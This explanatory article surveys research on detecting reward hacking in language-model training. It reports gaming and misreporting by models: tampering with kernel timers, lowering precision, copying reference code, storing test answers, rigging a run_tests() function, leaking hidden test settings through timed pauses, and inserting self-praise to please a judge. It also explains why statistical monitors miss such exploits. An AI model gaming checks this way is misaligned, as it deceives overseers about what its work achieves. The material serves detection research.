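Tampering with the timer could produce almost any speedup, but the gain from lower precision is usually limited. On an NVIDIA H200, for example, switching from the TF32 number format to the smaller BF16 format doubles the peak calculation rate. A gain that size is well within the range of legitimate speedups, so lowering precision, the most common exploit, may be one of the hardest to find from the score alone.

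The limit also depends on which precision the rules allow. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* describes a check that flags a kernel if its runtime is more than 10% below the limit. The study's rules allow 16-bit arithmetic, so the check uses the 16-bit limit even when the task is in 32-bit numbers. Otherwise, legitimate 16-bit kernels could run faster than the limit allows and be wrongly flagged.

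Other errors are harder to fix. The calculation assumes that the chip never fetches the same data twice, which can put the limit below what any real kernel could achieve and let more exploits pass. The tool that Lin and colleagues use accounts for the size of the data but not its values, so a legitimate kernel that takes advantage of repeated values might beat the limit.

Budanaz and colleagues combine a hardware limit with a second bound on implausible speedups and an automatic search for suspicious code. Together, these checks flagged only 54 of 10,633 graded submissions for manual inspection, so even a small team could read all of those kernels.

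### Gaming at ordinary speeds

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against relying on the score. They tested seven language models on KernelBench, with a faster PyTorch baseline and hidden tests that rescaled the inputs or reversed their signs. The hidden tests caught a kernel with an apparent speedup of 374×. It returned its input unchanged because that happened to be correct for the original test data.

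That left 453 kernels that passed every test and still beat PyTorch. Two language models reviewed the code of each one, and both flagged the same six. Zhang and colleagues then read those six and decided that two were legitimate, which left four genuine hacks, or 0.9%. (Their appendix still describes all six as hacks in places.)

The four gamed kernels had speedups of 8.3×, 4.3×, 1.1× and 1.02×. The two legitimate kernels that the reviewers had flagged reached 2.2× and 1.7×, and another legitimate kernel reached 8.5×. No speedup cutoff separates the gamed kernels from the legitimate ones. A dip test would not have helped either, because with 453 results it can't detect fewer than about 23 gamed kernels, however fast they are.

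The count of four may be too low. Another 42 kernels were flagged by only one of the two reviewers. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these flags to arguable edge cases, but eight of the kernels used incorrect algebra that happened to give acceptable outputs. If all 42 were hacks, the total would be 46, or about 10%.

These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who examined programs from before they fixed the timer. Zhang and colleagues audited only kernels that had passed stricter tests, which had already removed the 374× exploit. Good tests can remove the most obvious hacks and leave those with ordinary scores, so the absence of a second peak is weak evidence that no gaming remains.

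Some exploits don't make a kernel faster. Baronio and colleagues found that smaller models often copied the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel. A copy runs at about the same speed as the original, so it gets a reward of about 1.3, the same as a genuine kernel that matches PyTorch's speed.

Training can still strongly reinforce copying if the copy is the only attempt in its group that earns a reward. Baronio and colleagues responded by switching to a more capable model and giving zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's own functions.

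*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes six kinds of hack that appeared during reinforcement learning. In some, the program called the existing routine directly or added a custom kernel that did nothing useful. The original calculation still runs in these cases, so speedups should be near or slightly below 1×.

Gaming can lower a score. Budanaz and colleagues describe a run in which a model submitted code that paused for longer or shorter depending on hidden test settings, so that the reported speedup would reveal them. The attempt failed because the final grade used different hidden inputs, and the model's final answer scored about 1×. A search for unusually high scores would have missed both the slow submissions and the final answer.

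### Testing the released data

None of these kernel studies reports a test of unimodality, such as the dip test, or breaks its speedups down by type of exploit. Lin and colleagues publish histograms only for accepted solutions. They also use a different score, which is 0.5 for a kernel that matches the baseline and 1 for one that reaches the hardware limit. Zhang and colleagues publish cumulative speedup curves but leave out every kernel that failed a hidden test.

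Budanaz and colleagues released all of their grader's observations, so someone could run a dip test on them. The test would probably reject unimodality if the log speedups from every task were pooled, whether or not any kernel was gamed, as with easy and hard prompts. The scoring rule can also create a spike at 1, because it sets a speedup to exactly 1 when the timing difference is not statistically significant.

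The pooled test would also be too weak to detect the suspicious submissions. Even if all 54 were gamed and had very large speedups, they would make up only 0.5% of the results and could produce a dip of at most about 0.0025, below the critical value of about 0.005 for 10,633 results.

A more useful analysis would time each kernel on the original inputs and again on new ones, then compare the two log speedups. Differences between tasks and between legitimate algorithms would mostly cancel out. A kernel that returned stored answers would stand out even if it were the only one. For example, the 5,309× kernel's speedup fell by a factor of about 265 on new inputs. An exploit that hides work from the timer would do so on both sets of inputs, so finding it would require changing the timer.

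## When gamed and honest outcomes earn the same reward

A gamed kernel can at least have a different speedup from an honest one. A scorer that only accepts or rejects gives gamed and honest successes the same reward of 1, so they can't be told apart by reward, however large the sample is.

### Why no test on the rewards can work

Let $q$ be the share of successful outcomes that are gamed. The rewards of all the successes follow the mixture

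$$f(x) = (1-q)\,f_{\text{honest}}(x) + q\,f_{\text{gamed}}(x)$$

If the two densities on the right are equal, $f$ is the same for every value of $q$, so a batch in which every success is honest has the same reward distribution as one in which every success is gamed. The dip test is equally likely to reject unimodality in both, so its power against gaming is no higher than its false alarm rate. The same is true of any other statistic calculated from the rewards, whether the scores are continuous or pass-or-fail. Gaming can still raise the overall pass rate by turning failures into accepted hacks, but real improvement raises it too.

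Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a stronger result in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They study a verifier, an automatic check that gives each response a reward of 0 or 1, and assume that it accepts every correct response. A hack is a wrong response that the verifier accepts. They compare a case in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are hacks, keeping the verifier and training algorithm the same. The whole training record, including the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients, then has the same distribution in both cases. A monitor that uses only this record therefore raises the alarm equally often in both.

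Knowing that some hacks exist isn't enough to tell which responses are hacks. For any monitor and any accepted response, some definition of correctness is consistent with all of the verifier's behavior but makes the monitor mislabel that response at least half the time.

The theorem doesn't rule out finding hacks by reading the responses, even though the record includes their text. The proof covers every definition of correctness that fits the verifier, including absurd ones in which a program full of stored answers is the right solution. A person who recognises stored answers as cheating is using knowledge of the task that the record doesn't contain. The theorem shows that a monitor also needs such knowledge from outside the record.

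### 99.4% accepted, 2.2% correct

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model on a task with this flaw. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules in the prompt, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that was correct in those two digits but wrong in earlier ones, so copying the hint was a hack. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mix of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers the verifier would reject.

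After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The dip statistic would have fallen as hacking increased. If the starting model reproduced the mix of examples, 40% of its rewards were 0 and the dip was 0.2, which is highly significant in a batch of 256. By the end, only 0.6% of the rewards were 0 and the dip was 0.003, so the test would no longer have rejected unimodality, even though about 98% of the accepted responses were hacks.

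A rising reward says equally little about correctness. If $p$ is the share of responses the verifier accepts and $q$ is now the hacked share of those, the share of correct responses is $p(1-q)$. Correctness falls whenever

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

so that the shift towards hacks outweighs the gain in acceptance. In simpler simulated tasks, correctness rose when 10% of accepted responses were hacks at the start. It rose and then fell when the starting share was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%. Acceptance increased in all three cases.

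Moya and colleagues propose auditing some accepted responses to check whether they are really correct. They then adjust the training update to make the hacks found by the audits less likely, using a correction designed not to slow the rise in acceptance. The model reached 97.2% correctness when every accepted response was audited, and still reached 95.2% when only a quarter were. The audits were perfect, which is easy to arrange when a short program can calculate the right digits, but human audits of open-ended work would contain mistakes.

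### What a reward of 3.5 can contain

In the coding experiments of Deng and colleagues, three groups of programs could earn the same reward of 3.5. Some programs were full solutions, and some had stored the answers to the prompt's example tests. Others were honest attempts that worked on the examples but missed unusual cases, which Deng and colleagues labelled neither correct nor hacks. The experiments recorded 325 training runs with more than 19.3 million rollouts.

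Most of the runs had a different loophole. The prompt said that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the program, but didn't show it. The model could write its own version, and passing that version earned full reward. Deng and colleagues counted any program with a rigged test function as a hack, because the rigged tests showed an intention to cheat. This included programs that also solved the problem, which Moya and colleagues' definition would count as correct. It also included programs whose rigged tests failed to help, although these would earn only the half point for compiling.

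Deng and colleagues used these behaviour labels to forecast hacking with *SimHack*, a simulator that tracks the probabilities of correct, hacked and other responses to each prompt. After fitting it to ten runs of a small model, they predicted when half of a larger model's rollouts would be hacks. Across eight training recipes, the error in the median step averaged 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs of the same recipe. Both errors were zero for one recipe, probably because no run reached that level of hacking before training ended. Without that recipe, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%. With rewards instead of labels, correct and hacked successes would have merged into one category.

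### Distance from normal responses

Groups with equal rewards may still differ on another measurement. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use the internal representation of a reward model. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a list of numbers, which is a point in a latent space. Training encourages the model to keep information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest.

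They first collect responses from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning, and calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of their points. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new response $s$ is

$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$$

This is a distance measured in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations between the numbers. If the original points follow a multivariate normal distribution, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives each response a p-value. Miao and colleagues flag a response as hacked if its p-value is below a threshold such as 0.01, and measure the severity of hacking by the share of responses flagged.

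They tested the idea on four language models and fifteen datasets. GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked if they showed known faults such as excessive caution, repetition or missing the point of the question. The responses labelled as hacked were much further from the original responses than the others were, and their distances formed a separate distribution. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply.

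The separation between hacked and normal responses depends strongly on the representation. In an ordinary reward model's latent space, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacks. Even in InfoRM's space, Euclidean distances for hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily. The labels also came from a list of known faults, so the results don't show that unfamiliar exploits would be outliers or that useful new skills wouldn't be.

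A dip test would suit these distances well because they are continuous and, if the normality assumption holds, the normal responses have a single peak. But counting flags is more sensitive when the reference distribution is trustworthy. Among 1,000 responses, the dip test needs a tight, distant group of about 34. At a threshold of 0.01, about 10 normal responses would be flagged by chance and 16 flags would be significant, so about six hacked responses could be enough.

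However, that calculation requires the 1% rate to be accurate. Miao and colleagues discard reference points far from the centre to make the rest look more normal, which makes the remaining spread too small. In one dimension, for example, estimating the spread from the middle 95% of a normal sample would raise the rate of false flags from 1% to about 2.5%. A thousand normal responses would then produce about 25 flags, and the count would almost always look significant. The dip test avoids this problem because it needs no reference sample. But if every response became a hack, the distances might form one peak again, and only the comparison with the original responses would reveal the change.

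### How early the reasoning earns its reward

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, but they may need very little of it when they exploit a loophole. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use this to define a measurement called TRACE in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*. They cut a response's reasoning short at several points, make the model answer immediately each time, and record how often the answer earns the reward. TRACE is the area under the curve of this success rate against the fraction of reasoning kept.

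Suppose an honest response has success rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 when the model keeps 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. The area under the curve of success rate against the fraction of reasoning kept is 0.40. A response that copies a leaked answer might have rates of 0.2, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of 0.875. Both responses earn full reward. TRACE bases its threshold on the model before reinforcement learning, and an area well above that model's usual value is suspicious. In experiments on maths and coding tasks with loopholes, TRACE outperformed language models that read the reasoning for signs of cheating.

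A dip test on these areas would need many sampled answers at each cut, since one answer per cut would limit each area to a few possible values. The task would also need to stay constant, because models can answer easy questions with little reasoning. TRACE should be worse at detecting exploits that take long reasoning to work out, such as a carefully rigged test function.

### Changing what might be exploited

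*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) describes the Evaluator Stress Test, which changes the outcome itself and scores it again. For a written answer, one set of changes affects only the format, such as turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, and another affects only the content. In a simulated environment, the equivalent of a format change might be to adjust the physics slightly, which would spoil a strategy that relies on a bug.

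Let $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ be the average fall in score after format changes and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ the average fall after content changes, each over five versions. The test statistic is

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A high $G$ means that the score depends mostly on format. Akter and colleagues choose the threshold that works best on a separate set of human-labelled examples, which was 0.6 for language models.

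In one of their examples, the rewards are nearly equal. A language model judge gave 8.2 out of 10 to a repetitive answer full of headings and 8.1 to a clear summary, whereas human raters gave them 5.1 and 7.9. The falls in score were 0.31 for format and −0.12 for content in the repetitive answer, and 0.08 and 0.15 in the summary. The formula gives a $G$ of about 1.63 for the repetitive answer and 0.35 for the summary, so the threshold separates the two even though the judge scored them almost equally.

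The main evaluation in reinforcement learning covered 15 environments, five algorithms and 2,156 episodes labelled by experts. The full system flagged 81.7% of the gamed episodes (recall), and 78.4% of the episodes it flagged were gamed (precision). It combines the stress test with other detectors, including one that tracks the correlation between the reward and the true objective, so these figures may not describe $G$ alone.

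Precision also depends on how common gaming is. Gaming rates ranged from 17.8% to 26.4% across the algorithms. At a rate of 22%, the reported precision and recall imply that the system wrongly flags about 6.4% of honest episodes. If only 2% of episodes were gamed and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 21%.

For language models, Akter and colleagues labelled 1,200 responses and reported two sets of overall results. The higher set, 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall, equals the best of the eight combinations of task and judge, so it can't be an average. The lower set, 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall, is close to the average of all eight.

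The test is much weaker against exploits that don't depend on format. On its own, it detected 14% of confident false statements, 12% of answers that simply agreed with the user, and 18% of invented citations. Adding the detector that compares judge scores with human ones raised detection to between 71% and 75%, but that detector requires human ratings.

$G$ is a poor choice for a dip test. The repetitive answer's $G$ already falls outside the range of 0 to 1 that Akter and colleagues describe. When the two falls nearly cancel, a tiny error can also change $G$ greatly. With $\Delta_{\text{fmt}} = 0.05$, changing $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ from −0.04 to −0.06 moves $G$ from 5 to −5. It would be better to run the dip test on $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$, for answers to the same kind of task, and check whether a group of unusually format-dependent answers appears.

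### Splitting the reward into its parts

Sometimes experimenters can arrange to know which part of a reward is undeserved. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on rewards from a language-model judge that followed a written list of criteria, or rubric. They then added a deliberate flaw:

$$\text{proxy reward} = \text{clean reward} + 0.5\,b$$

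Here $b$ is 1 if the response has a chosen superficial feature, such as praising itself, and 0 otherwise. The experiments tested four features on each of two datasets, one for instruction following and one for health questions. In six of the eight settings, the model learned to exploit the flaw, and the proxy reward kept climbing while the clean reward levelled off or fell. In the other two, no hacking appeared during the training runs.

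The average gap between the two rewards is half the share of responses with the feature, so a gap of 0.4 means that 80% of responses have it. Wang and colleagues date the start of hacking to the first step at which both this gap and the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses pass set thresholds. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most common starting step, which ranged from 68 to 478 across the six settings. In one setting, the twelve pairs gave starting steps between 301 and 443, so the date depended partly on the choice of thresholds.

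The proxy reward alone hides much of this. An honest response with a clean reward of 0.9 and a hacked one with a clean reward of 0.4 both earn 0.9. If clean rewards were normally distributed around these two values with the same standard deviation, two groups of equal size would form separate peaks only if that standard deviation were below 0.25. Once every response had the feature, there would be a single peak again. Outside such an experiment, nobody knows $b$, and the clean judge may also be flawed.

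### When a measurement detects only change

A measurement can separate a hacked model from a normal one merely because the two behave differently. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a LessWrong post, tests this with a small language model that plays the word-guessing game Wordle. The flawed reward favoured letters in the wrong place over letters in the right place. The true score gave more credit for solving a game quickly. A model counted as hacked if its flawed reward rose and its true score fell in direct tests.

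The experiment asked whether 2,000 games logged from an ordinary model could reveal that another model was hacked. Each logged game gets a weight $w$, which is how much more likely the new model would have been to make the same guesses. The effective sample size, as a share of the $n$ games, is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{n \sum w^2}$$

It is near 1 when the two models play similarly and near 0 when a few games carry almost all the weight. The post also reports how often the new model made guesses the logged model would rarely make.

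| New model | Result of direct tests | ESS | Rare guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly altered training | True score about the same | 0.64 | 5% |
| More training by a good teacher | Flawed reward and true score up | 0.03 | 1% |
| Badly chosen training games | Flawed reward and true score down | 0.12 | 12% |
| Suspected hacker, later withdrawn | Flawed reward up, true score about the same | 0.00 | 12% |
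| Hacker that solved more games | Flawed reward up, true score down | 0.00 | 15% |
| Hacker that solved few games | Flawed reward up, true score down | 0.00 | 15% |

A low ESS identified models that had changed a lot, including one that had only improved. The rate of rare guesses ranked the models more sensibly, but the author noticed this only after seeing the results. That rate was also the same for the withdrawn hacker, whose true score hadn't changed, as for the model that had become worse.

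For a fairer comparison, the author adjusted a benign model until the variance of its weights was close to that of the hacker that solved more games. The author then calculated six diagnostics on 20 subsets of the logs. Three of them, including ESS, separated the two models perfectly. To count as specific to hacking, a diagnostic also had to correlate more strongly with the gap between flawed reward and true score than with the variance of the weights, by a margin of at least 0.15 set in advance. None of the six passed. ESS came closest, with an absolute correlation of 0.44 when it needed 0.50.

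The failure is weaker evidence than it seems. With only 20 subsets, a correlation of 0.44 is compatible with true values from about 0 to 0.74, and the estimated gap was unreliable because it used the hacker's unstable weights. The perfect separation calls for equal caution, because the 20 subsets came from one hacker and one benign model and so amount to a single comparison. A dip test on all 40 ESS values might well find two peaks, but they would correspond to two models that differ in many ways besides hacking.

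### Checking a detected group

Whatever measurement produces two groups, someone has to check whether one of them consists of gamed outcomes. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Write down what counts as gaming, and fix the cut point, before reading any outcomes.
2. Draw a random sample from each side of the cut, shuffle the two samples together and remove the scores.
3. Have people or hidden tests judge each outcome by a measure that the training reward didn't use.
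4. Calculate precision and recall, weighting each sample by the size of the group it came from.
5. Repeat with the same cut on new prompts and new training runs.

The definition of gaming has to come first because reasonable people disagree about cases like the correct program with a rigged test function. Judges should not see the scores, because a judge who knows an outcome scored suspiciously high will look harder for cheating.

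Suppose 200 of 1,000 rollouts are above the cut and 800 are below it. We read 50 from each group and judge 40 of the high-scoring ones and two of the low-scoring ones to be gamed. Precision is 40/50, or 80%. To estimate recall, we scale each sample up to the size of its group. This gives about 160 gamed rollouts above the cut and 32 below, so recall is 160/192, or 83%. Without scaling, we would get 40/42, or 95%, which is too high because low-scoring rollouts are 80% of the total but only half of the sample.

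The 95% confidence interval for precision is roughly 67% to 89%. Finding two gamed rollouts in the low sample of 50 is consistent with anywhere from 4 to 110 among the 800, so recall could be anywhere from 59% to 98% even if the figure of 160 were exact. A judge who wrongly labels 4% of honest rollouts as gamed would also report about two in the low sample, on average, if there were none. Testing the judges on outcomes whose status is already known therefore helps, as does reading more of the low group if recall matters.

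If gaming is similarly common on both sides of the cut, the cut separates something else, such as difficulty or writing style. If every success earns the same reward, we can't divide successes by reward, but we can sample the accepted outcomes at random. In Moya and colleagues' final model, about 98% of accepted responses were hacks, so checking a handful would have been enough to find hacks.

An independent measure must not share the weaknesses of the reward. Wang and colleagues' model that learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a separate instruction-following test, while a model trained without the flaw scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as judge, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the habits the hacked models learned also appeal to that judge.

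The Wordle experiment shows why the last step is necessary. The withdrawn hacker's true score fell by 0.051, which passed the original check. *A gated Wordle testbed* then reports two repeats of the same training recipe, with every model tested on the same secret words, in which the true score changed by −0.002 and +0.002. The first result was luck, helped by a noisy comparison that tested different models on different words. A cut point chosen from one batch can also look best by luck, so it has to stay fixed when the new data arrive.
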